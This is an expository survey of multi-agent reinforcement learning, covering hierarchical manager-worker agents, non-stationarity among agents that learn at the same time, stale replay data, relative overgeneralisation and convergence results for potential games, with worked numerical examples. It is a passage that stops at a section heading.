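# Coordinating nested learning agents without central control: non-stationarity and communication overhead in multi-agent reinforcement learning

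## Learning agents arranged in levels

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents (robots, game players, software programs) learning by trial and error in a shared environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes its application to warehouse robots and aerial delivery. Some multi-agent systems are arranged in levels, where agents at the top guide agents below them and only those at the bottom act on the world. If all of them learn at once, the problem each agent faces keeps changing, because the other agents are part of it. Agents can reduce this difficulty by exchanging messages, but messages take bandwidth, time and computation. The same two problems arise when engineers train one language model to divide up a task and others to carry out the parts.

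### A single learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives the *state* $s_t$, a description of the situation, at each step $t$ and picks an *action* $a_t$. One step later the environment returns a numerical *reward* $r_{t+1}$ and a new state. The standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, through probabilities that never change. This assumption holds well enough for a lone robot in an empty room but fails when the robot is among other learning robots, which causes much of the difficulty in the field.

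The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for acting: $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write the *value* of a state under a policy as the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \;\middle|\; s_t = s, \pi \right]$$

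The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it arrives on the next step, as 8.1 if it arrives on the third, and as about 0.06 if it arrives on the fiftieth. An agent that plans one small step at a time therefore gives almost no weight to distant rewards, which is one reason to add a manager that decides less often.

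Value has a recursive form: a state is worth the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the worth of the state that follows, on average. So a learner can correct its estimates after every step and need not wait for the end of the task. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action and updates it by

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

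where $s'$ is the next state, $b$ ranges over the actions open there, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the target $y$ is a fresh estimate built on the reward that has just arrived. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target comes to $1 + 2.7 = 3.7$, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 2 to 2.17. With one agent that sees the full state, Q-learning converges on the right values provided the agent keeps exploring and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

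Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without using a table of values, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the *actor*, and an estimate of future reward, called the *critic*. The training algorithm uses the critic to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which appears throughout this literature, is an actor-critic method.

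Learners also differ in which experience they train on. An *on-policy* learner such as PPO acts with its current policy, updates on the results, and discards the data. An *off-policy* learner can train on data that other policies produced, including its own earlier ones. Deep Q-networks, the 2015 version of Q-learning that replaced the table with a neural network, are off-policy. They save each step's state, action, reward and next state as a record in a *replay buffer*, and train on records drawn from it at random. Random sampling breaks up the similarity between consecutive steps, which steadies training, and reusing records lets the network learn more from each step. However, an old record is useful only if the same action in the same state would still lead to the same kind of result.

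### Several learners with partial views

In *TAG*, Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues (2025) use a standard test called Simple Spread, with four simulated robots and four landmarks in a flat arena and episodes of 100 steps. The team does well when each robot covers a different landmark and no two collide. The task is easy for a planner that sees everything, and they wrote a short rule by hand that assigns each robot a landmark and sends it there by the shortest path. It is much harder for four separate learners to reach a sensible division of landmarks from rewards alone.

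Suppose further that each robot senses only what is near it and that the team shares one reward. The usual formal model is then the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by the following parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the four robots |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{I}$ | the set of agents | robots 1 to 4 |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the states of the world, with a distribution over starting states | positions of all robots and landmarks |
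| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | stay, or move in one of four directions |
| $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ | the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ | how the four moves together change the positions |
| $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ | the single reward for the whole team | higher for covered landmarks, lower for collisions |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | whatever lies in that robot's sensor range |
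| $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ | the probability of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ leads to $s'$ | how reliable the sensors are |
| $\mathcal{H}$, $\gamma$ | the number of steps, and the discount rate (most work uses one or the other) | 100 steps |

The bold $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4 \rangle$ is the *joint action*, the actions all the robots take at one step. The next state and the reward both depend on all of it. Each robot controls only its own entry, and because they all move at the same moment, none can see the others' choices before making its own.

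A solution is a set of local policies, one for each agent. Each policy maps the agent's own history of actions and observations, $h_i$, to its next action. The agent needs this history because one observation is often not enough. For example, a robot should remember that it passed an occupied landmark a few steps ago. But the number of possible policies grows quickly. If each robot has five moves and a sensor with two readings, and the task lasts three steps, a robot can meet seven observation histories ($1 + 2 + 4$). It then has $5^7 = 78{,}125$ possible deterministic policies, and a team of four has about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. In the worst case, the time needed to find the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas the single-agent problem with a visible state takes polynomial time. Practical methods therefore search for good policies rather than the best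 one.

A shared reward also creates a credit assignment problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives an example in which two agents collect resources on a grid and the team gets +1 for each resource. Agent A notices a resource but mistakenly walks away from it, while agent B picks up a different one in the same step. Because the team reward is positive, A's learning algorithm reinforces walking away.

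### Three ways to organise the learning

The most direct response to these problems is to treat all the agents as one. A central controller collects every agent's observations and chooses a joint action, which specifies one action for each agent, so any single-agent method can be used. If each robot has five possible moves, the controller must choose among 625 joint actions for four robots and nearly ten million for ten. It also needs a fast, reliable link to every robot for as long as they run. Most research therefore lets agents act separately, and the main approaches differ in what the agents may share.

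With *independent learning*, each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This approach has the fewest requirements, and it is the only option when agents must learn during deployment with no prior training phase and no way to exchange information. Amato notes that these methods generally assume, usually without stating it, that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same stretch of experience. Their convergence guarantees no longer hold if the agents don't do this.

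*Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) is the most common approach. Training takes place in a simulator, and the algorithm can use any information available there. For example, it can use a critic that takes in all four robots' positions and moves, though the critic's input grows with every agent added. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each robot acts on local information alone. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and counts even *parameter sharing*, where all agents train one common network, as a form of it.

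In the remaining approach, *learners exchange messages* during training and usually during execution too. Papers often call such methods "fully decentralised", which can be confused with independent learning; Amato prefers "distributed" or "networked". The designs vary in what the agents send, when, and to whom. These choices matter because messages take time, add overhead and carry noise. Without those limits, every agent should send everything it observes at every step, and the team would in effect become the single central agent again.

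### Managers and workers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of Q-learners in which managers set tasks for sub-managers, which learned to carry them out. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues introduced a general formalism for extended courses of action, which they called *options*. Each option consists of a policy, a set of states where it may start, and a rule for when it stops.

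In the simplest hierarchy, a *worker* acts in the environment at every step, and a *manager* issues a signal only occasionally. The worker observes this signal along with the state, so its policy $\pi_w(s, g, a)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given signal $g$. The worker can learn what $g$ means from rewards. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, commands such as "south" began as arbitrary labels and acquired meaning through the rewards that followed. The manager rewarded its subordinate for carrying out a command, even if the command was poor, and withheld the reward if the subordinate reached the manager's own goal without carrying it out. The lower levels could therefore learn to move around the maze before the system had ever found the final goal.

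From the manager's side the loop looks just like the one for a single learner. A signal goes out, and an observation and a reward come back. What lies in between is the world *plus the worker*. For a signal that lasts one step, the manager's transition probabilities are

$$P(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_a \pi_w(s, g, a)\; T(s, a, s')$$

In this sense, a lower level becomes the environment of the level above. The worker's policy is part of the manager's "laws of nature". If the signal lasts several steps, those laws include the worker's policy once for each step.

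Paolo and colleagues stack this arrangement twice for the four-robot task. Four bottom agents each steer one robot, two middle agents each guide a pair of robots, and one top agent guides the middle agents. Each upper level acts once for every two steps of the level beneath it, so in a 100-step episode a bottom agent makes 100 decisions, a middle agent 50 and the top agent 25. In each full cycle, the top agent sends a signal to each middle agent. Each middle agent combines this signal with what it has received from below and sends a signal to each of its two robots, which move twice. Observations and rewards then travel up to the middle agents, which signal again, and the robots move twice more before the top agent chooses again. All seven agents update their policies as they go, with no central training.

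Whether to call this decentralised is partly a matter of taste. Paolo and colleagues do, since each agent learns on its own and interacts only with its neighbours in the hierarchy. Amato does not call several earlier manager-and-worker systems decentralised, because the upper agent needs information about the others while the team is running. Both views are reasonable, since the one-two-four team trains much as independent learners do but exchanges messages when it runs. It may also fall outside the Dec-POMDP model, which gives all agents the same reward, because some hierarchies reward managers and workers differently.

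Three difficulties follow from the set-up. The first is that each robot's peers change their behaviour as they learn. For example, robot 1 may learn to leave the northern landmark alone because robot 2 always takes it. If robot 2's policy then shifts towards the eastern landmark, robot 1's estimates become wrong even though the arena itself has not changed. A replay buffer makes this worse because it fills with records of how the other robots used to behave, so Paolo and colleagues chose on-policy learners.

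The agents at each level also change as they learn. A signal from the top agent that used to send the left-hand pair west may send them south after a few hundred updates to the middle agents, so what the top agent learned about that signal is out of date. The middle agents have a similar problem, because they have to respond to signals while the top agent is still changing how it uses them.

Sending messages also adds overhead. If the four robots all reported to one another at every step, they would send 12 messages a step, or 1,200 an episode, and forty robots would send 1,560 a step. A hierarchy needs far fewer connections as the team grows, because each agent below the top has a single link upwards, so seven agents need only six links. But the top agent then receives only the information that the middle agents pass on. If they leave out that two robots are heading for the same landmark,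 the top agent can detect the problem only through a lower reward than expected.

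## Why agents that learn at the same time destabilise one another

Robot 1's estimates became wrong because robot 2's behaviour kept changing. This problem can arise whenever two or more learners share an environment, even without a hierarchy, and even if they have the same goal and can observe everything.

### The problem one agent faces

Hold the policies of all agents except agent $i$ fixed. In each state the others then choose their actions with fixed probabilities, so agent $i$'s own action leads to each next state with a fixed probability as well:

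$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(s, a_j) \Big)\, T(s, \langle a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i} \rangle, s')$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $i$, and the expected reward $R_i(s, a_i)$ is an average of the same kind. This is the manager's formula again, with peers in place of the worker. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that if the peers keep their policies fixed for a whole episode, the one-agent problem reproduces agent $i$'s experience and expected return exactly. The agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process within an episode, but that process changes in the next episode, after the peers have updated.

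Suppose robot 1 earns +1 for reaching the northern landmark alone and −1 for colliding with robot 2 there. If robot 2 goes north 90% of the time, robot 1's expected reward for going north is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. If robot 2 later goes north only 20% of the time, that expected reward rises to $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$, even though the function $T$ has not changed.

The convergence guarantee for Q-learning assumes that $P$ and $R$ are fixed, so the estimates converge to a single correct table of values. When other agents are also learning, the correct table depends on their policies and changes whenever they update. The guarantee also requires the learning rate to shrink over time, which makes the agent slower to adapt to these changes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can rise or fall even if its own policy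 never changes.

Competing agents can keep adapting to each other forever. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then learns to play rock, and the cycle continues. Agents with a common goal sometimes do even worse than cycle.

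### Three agents that overshoot

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take a small estimation problem from earlier work by Afshari and Mahajan. Three agents try to estimate a number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent $i$ sees only $y_i = x + v_i$, where the noise $v_i$ has variance 0.5 and is independent of everyone else's. It reports $K_i y_i$, where the *gain* $K_i$ is the one thing it can adjust. The team's estimate is the average of the three reports, and all three agents want to minimise its mean squared error:

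$$E = \Big(1 - \frac{K_1 + K_2 + K_3}{3}\Big)^2 + \frac{0.5}{9}\left(K_1^2 + K_2^2 + K_3^2\right)$$

The first term is the error from scaling $x$ wrongly and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to $K_1$ to zero gives $3K_1 + 2(K_2 + K_3) = 6$, and likewise for the others, so each agent's best response is

$$K_i = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3} \sum_{j \neq i} K_j$$

All three conditions hold together when every gain is $6/7 \approx 0.86$, and the error is then $1/7 \approx 0.14$, the lowest possible.

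Suppose all the gains start at zero and the agents update simultaneously. Each agent computes its best response to two partners that contribute nothing, which is a gain of 2. If only one agent made this change, the error would fall from 1 to 0.33. But all three make it, so the team overshoots and the error rises to 1.67. Each agent then corrects for two partners that contribute far too much. The table compares this with agents that update one after another, each using the others' latest gains.

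| Round | Simultaneous: every gain | Error | In turn: the three gains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 2, 0.67, 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 2.85 | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 4.96 | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −1.85 | 8.70 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.74 | 0.14 |

The eigenvalues of the update explain the difference. An eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies one pattern of error each round, and the process settles only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. For simultaneous updates, Nekoei and colleagues find the eigenvalues $-4/3$, $2/3$ and $2/3$. The two values of $2/3$ apply to differences between the agents, which shrink towards zero. The $-4/3$ applies to the error that all three agents share, which changes sign and grows by a third each round. When the agents update in turn, the eigenvalues are 0 and $(14 \pm \sqrt{20}\,i)/27$.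 The largest size among these, called the spectral radius, is about 0.54, so the error in the gains roughly halves each round in the long run.

They also prove that taking turns works more generally. If only one agent changes its policy at a time, and it switches to its best response, the team's performance can't fall. Since rewards are bounded, performance must level off, and at the limit no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. That limit needn't be the best joint policy, though it is in the estimation problem because the error there is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Taking turns is slow, so they also propose letting the waiting agents learn at a lower rate.

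### More agents, smaller steps

Nekoei and colleagues stop at three agents. The extension to $n$ agents is a calculation added here, not a result from their paper. If the team's estimate averages $n$ reports with the same noise, the best response becomes $K_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(n - \sum_{j \neq i} K_j\big)$, and the eigenvalue of the shared error is

$$\lambda = -\frac{n-1}{1.5}$$

With two agents this is $-0.67$ and simultaneous updates converge. With three they don't, and every further agent makes the overshoot larger.

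A natural repair is for each agent to move only a fraction $\beta$ of the way to its best response. The shared error then changes by a factor of $1 - \beta\big(1 + (n-1)/1.5\big)$ per round, which stays above $-1$ only if

$$\beta < \frac{2}{1 + (n-1)/1.5}$$

| Agents | Eigenvalue with full steps | Step must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.67 | 1.20 (full steps are safe) |
| 3 | −1.33 | 0.86 |
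| 10 | −6 | 0.29 |
| 100 | −66 | 0.03 |

At a safe step size, the differences between the agents' gains shrink slowly. Each round multiplies them by $1 - \beta/3$, so a hundred agents at the largest safe step need about 70 rounds to halve them.

These numbers apply only to this problem, where every agent's contribution is a substitute for every other's. Agents whose actions barely affect one another would not overshoot like this. Neural-network learners also take small gradient steps instead of jumping to an exact best response, so they behave more like the damped version. Researchers noticed that independent learning often works in practice well before anyone could explain it, and these small steps may be part of the reason.

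### Records of partners who no longer exist

Small steps don't help an agent whose replay buffer still holds results from policies its partners no longer use. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) write out the equation that the agent's Q-values should satisfy and identify the term that goes stale as the product of the other agents' policies, which also appears in $P_i$.

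One of their two remedies corrects for the change directly. When an agent stores a record, it also stores how likely its partners were to choose the actions they took. When the algorithm later trains on that record, it weights it by the ratio of the partners' current probability of choosing those actions to the stored one. If a partner's probability of taking an action has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the record gets a tenth of the weight. With several partners the ratios multiply, and the weights become erratic. The method also needs access to every agent's policy, and the correction is no longer exact when agents have only partial views.

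Their other remedy is to tell the network how old each record is. In principle, the Q-values would be stationary if the network took the partners' policies as an extra input, but those policies are themselves neural networks, which are too large to use this way. Foerster and colleagues observe that the buffer holds experience only from the sequence of policies the partners actually used during training, so it should be enough to indicate when in that sequence a record was made. Their *fingerprint* adds two numbers to each observation: the training iteration and the exploration rate, which is how often agents act at random.

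They tested both on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate learner controlling each marine on the team. The fingerprint greatly improved a network without memory. The importance weights helped only slightly, because most of them became tiny as exploration fell, so few records still counted. Using both together worked no better than the fingerprint alone.

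Two of their results limit how much of the instability can be attributed to stale data. Uncorrected replay beat training without replay in every setting, even though it required the network to learn "a best-response policy to every historical policy of the other agents". And in the three-marine battle, neither remedy improved networks with memory, which could infer from allies' apparently random moves that a record came from early in training. Choosing on-policy learners, as Paolo and colleagues did, removes stale records by dropping replay, but also gives up the benefits of reusing data.

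### When the average hides the best action

Besides the problems caused by change, the averaging in $P_i$ and $R_i$ causes a separate failure, which can affect even an agent whose estimates are perfectly up to date.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example. Two agents each choose A, B or C. Each receives 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, the expected reward is $3p - 6(1-p)$ for playing A and $-6p$ for playing B or C. These are equal at $p = 2/5$. Agents that start by choosing at random play A only a third of the time, so both learn to avoid it. As each plays A less often, the other has less reason to play it.

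The standard test of this problem is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. The payoffs below come from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the rows reordered so that matching actions share a letter. Both agents receive the number shown.

| Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 1's average against a random partner |
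|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **11** | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A, which gives a payoff of 11. But against a partner that plays at random, C has by far the highest average payoff for agent 1, and agent 2's averages also favour C. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes what happens when agents learn from these averages. Both drift to C, for a payoff of 5. With a little exploration, one agent discovers that B does better against C, which raises the payoff to 6, and the other then switches to B, which raises it to 7. They stop there because an agent that tries A alone would lower the payoff from 7 to −30. If the partner plays only A and B, agent 1 does better with A than with C only when the partner plays A more than about 77% of the time.

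This is called *relative overgeneralisation*, where an agent prefers an action that does tolerably with many partner actions to one that does very well with the right one. More information in training doesn't necessarily fix it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the climbing game and finds that a critic that takes both agents' actions as input gives each agent the same policy gradient, on average, as a separate critic for that agent would. The central critic's estimate for A with A is 11, but each agent's update still averages over the partner's current policy.

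It takes neither large penalties nor hidden information to produce a trap of this kind. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use a game with one state and two actions, in which the agents get 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$$

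The slope with respect to $p$ is $3q - 1$, and with respect to $q$ it is $3p - 1$. When both probabilities are below a third, both slopes are negative, and gradient ascent leads both agents to choose $b$, which is worth 1. A single controller choosing the joint action would reach 2 from any mixed starting point, because for one agent in this setting every point where the policy gradient vanishes is a global optimum. This guarantee fails when the joint policy must be a product of separate policies. The example is milder than the climbing game, since agents that start at fifty-fifty find the better option.

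Some methods, called optimistic, get past the trap by giving less weight to disappointing results, since the partner may have caused them. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the optimistic method reaches a return of 275 in a repeated climbing game, or 11 on each of 25 plays, while the other methods get 150 or 175. Optimistic agents can be misled when rewards are noisy, because they can't tell a lucky draw from a well-chosen action by their partner. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and reports that many algorithms settle for the safer outcomes.

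### Where independent learners do converge

The failures above are real, but there are large classes of games in which independent learners provably settle down. The most studied is the *Markov potential game*. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define it by the existence of a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's interests:

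$$V_i^{\pi'}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) = \Phi^{\pi'}(s) - \Phi^{\pi}(s)$$

If any one agent $i$ changes its policy while the others keep theirs, moving the joint policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, agent $i$'s value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. A team that shares one reward and sees the full state satisfies this condition, with the team's value as $\Phi$.

The proof is short in outline. Since $\Phi$ and agent $i$'s value differ only by something agent $i$ can't affect, they have the same slope with respect to agent $i$'s policy. So when every agent climbs its own value at the same moment, with no communication, the team as a whole is performing ordinary gradient ascent on $\Phi$. Gradient ascent on a smooth function settles if the steps are small enough. The step size that Leonardos and colleagues use is

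$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2 n \gamma A_{\max}}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any of them has. For the four robots with five moves each and $\gamma = 0.9$, this comes to about 0.00003, and for forty robots to a tenth of that. The step shrinks as $1/n$, just as it does for a large team in the damped estimation problem. That problem has a potential too, namely the shared error with its sign reversed, so its divergence doesn't contradict the theorem. The agents there were taking steps that were too large.

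The agents reach a *Nash policy*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. In an $\epsilon$-Nash policy, no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. Neither is necessarily good for the team. B with B in the climbing game is a Nash policy, and so is $b$ with $b$ in the game of Zhang and colleagues. A team can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still get a payoff of 7 when 11 was possible.

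Later work has mostly improved the guaranteed convergence rate. The method of Leonardos and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples, so cutting $\epsilon$ to a tenth multiplies the iterations by a hundred and a million respectively. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduces the sampled rate to $1/\epsilon^5$, with no explicit dependence on the number of states. It also identifies a class of algorithms that converge in both cooperative games and two-player zero-sum games, without the players knowing which kind they are in. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reaches $1/\epsilon$ iterations, the same order as for a single agent, but assumes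 exact policy evaluation and a clear gap between the best and second-best actions.

The assumptions have loosened as well. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) allows the potential to be wrong by up to $\alpha$ and lets every agent learn continuously from a single cost sample per step, with no resets. The average distance from a Nash policy falls roughly as $T^{-2/15}$ after $T$ steps, down to a floor that depends partly on $\alpha$. At that rate, halving the shrinking part takes about 180 times as many steps, so the result is more a guarantee of eventual good behaviour than a practical forecast. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) drops the potential altogether but requires each agent's state to evolve independently of what the others do.

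Convergence is harder to achieve when agents can't see the full state. Zhang and colleagues construct a cooperative example where such agents stop learning at a policy that isn't even a Nash policy. At least one agent could do better by changing alone, but its gradient is zero. Adding a strong bonus for randomness in the policies restores convergence, but the agents then find the optimum of the reward plus the bonus rather than of the reward alone. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) obtain an approximate Nash policy without communication, and the resources needed don't grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their agents act on a recent window of their own history, which is enough if older information quickly loses relevance. But each agent's movements and observations must depend on its own state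 alone, with the agents linked only through rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover robots that sense or bump into one another, as warehouse robots do.

It can also be easy to miss that a game falls outside the potential class. In one example from Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 whenever the world is in state 0 and agent B earns 2 whenever it is in state 1, regardless of their actions. Neither state looks competitive on its own, but the agents' actions jointly determine the next state, and whatever fixed choice A makes, B can pick the action that moves play to state 1. This makes the game a version of matching pennies, with no stable pair of deterministic policies. Every Markov potential game has such a pair, so this game is not one.

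Games without such structure have few convergence guarantees. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, so we should not expect any learning rule to find one quickly in every game. Etesami cites a construction by Mazumdar and colleagues, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which policy gradient may fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium even when it starts near one. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) lists as a large open problem whether independent learners in general games reach even a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium.

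### Measuring the drift

Papers often attribute poor results to non-stationarity, but there have been few attempts to measure it. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the agents into groups and bounds how much one group's policy changes can alter the other agents' returns. The bound grows with the size of the rewards, how far each policy in the group has moved, and the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. This makes the bound too loose to predict what will happen in a given run. The paper instead uses the bound's components as a feedback signal to steer a language model towards demonstrations that disturb the other agents less.

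Malenfant asks how long something an agent has learned stays useful. Take a pattern that appears in most successful episodes, such as fetching a key before going to a door. As the peers update, the pattern's share of successes can fall. If each update moves the peers' policy by at most $c\eta$, where $\eta$ is their learning rate, the pattern stays above a chosen threshold for at least about

$$\frac{m\,p_0}{c\,\eta\,(H-1)}$$

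episodes. Here $m$ is the pattern's initial margin over the threshold, $p_0$ the share of episodes that succeed, and $H-1$ the maximum number of transitions in an episode. With a margin of 0.2, success half the time, 100 transitions and updates that shift action probabilities by at most 0.0001, the guaranteed lifetime is ten episodes. Halving the peers' learning rate doubles it. The inverse relation held almost perfectly in a small corridor task that Malenfant could solve exactly. The evidence from partners that really were learning is thinner: an exploratory reanalysis of eight pairings in a food-gathering game, which points the same way.

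Observing non-stationarity directly is harder still. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the randomness of a Q-learner's choices while a second Q-learner adapts alongside it. The first learner's choices stay unpredictable apart from brief spells of near-certainty, whereas a lone learner facing fixed odds would settle into near-certain choices. This is consistent with the two learners continuing to adjust to each other, though the paper cautions that tracking randomness in this way is not a test of stationarity.

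The team's return would be the most convenient signal of a change, because every training run already records it. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tried to use it to detect changes in a two-agent task, altering either the reward or the colours of the landmarks halfway through training. A statistical test on the raw returns detected each alteration in only one run out of three, and took thousands of episodes to do so. Smoothing the returns first reduced the delay to about 50 to 100 episodes, but also produced some 300 false alarms before the change. Their own detector, which tracks how much the smoothed return varies, needed about 250 episodes and raised around ten false alarms. These changes were abrupt and imposed from outside, whereas peers that learn alongside one another change a little with every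 update, so there is no single moment to detect.

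## How levels of a hierarchy disturb one another

If robot 1 moves north, it goes north whatever robot 2 has learned, though robot 2's policy affects how well the move turns out. A manager's signal "north", however, does nothing until a worker acts on it, so its effect depends entirely on the worker's policy. The worker also depends on the manager, which decides what the worker practises.

### What a goal leads to

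The one-step formula for the manager's transition probabilities averaged over the worker's next action. If a signal $g$ lasts $k$ steps, the average covers everything the worker might do in that time:

$$P_k(s_k \mid s_0, g) = \sum_{a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{k-1}, a_{k-1}} \; \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \pi_w(s_i, g, a_i)\; T(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$$

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) derives a function of this form for a two-level system. The manager's reward for issuing $g$ is a similar average of the rewards that arrive while the worker acts. The environment's function $T$ stays fixed, but $P_k$ includes the worker's policy $k$ times, so it can change whenever the worker learns. With several workers, $\pi_w$ becomes the product of all their policies, and the workers' effects on one another also affect the manager.

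The worker applies its policy many times while pursuing a goal, so small improvements in the policy can have large effects. Suppose a worker needs five correct moves in a row to reach its goal and makes each one with probability 0.6. It succeeds 8% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.9, it succeeds 59% of the time. Making each move one and a half times as reliable means the worker reaches the manager's goal more than seven times as often.

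This can happen even when the worker learns nothing. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) identify exploration as a second cause. If any random move spoils the attempt, a worker that knows all five moves but acts at random on 20% of steps succeeds 33% of the time. If the training schedule then lowers the random share to 5%, the worker succeeds 77% of the time.

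A worker that always reaches its goal can still disturb the manager by getting faster. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) describes this problem in environments where things move on their own. A robot that learns to reach a lift in 10 steps rather than 30 will find the lift on a different floor, so the same goal leads to a different state.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far one update to the worker can shift $P_k$. They measure the worker's change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and assume that it is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and goal. They measure the manager's change by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Their bound is

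$$\sqrt{2k\epsilon}\,\left(\frac{b\sqrt{c}}{f}\right)^{2k}$$

where $c$ is an upper limit on the transition probabilities, and $b$ and $f$ are upper and lower limits on the worker's action probabilities. The second factor can make the bound useless. With $k = 10$, $b = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$ and $c = 1$ it is about $10^{19}$, whereas total variation can never exceed 1.

A textbook argument, added here, gives a tighter limit. The worker's divergences add up to at most $k\epsilon$ over the $k$ steps, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation is at most $\sqrt{k\epsilon/2}$, or 0.22 for $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. One modest update to the worker could therefore change the probability of some outcome of a goal by up to 22 percentage points.

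### What the worker has to learn

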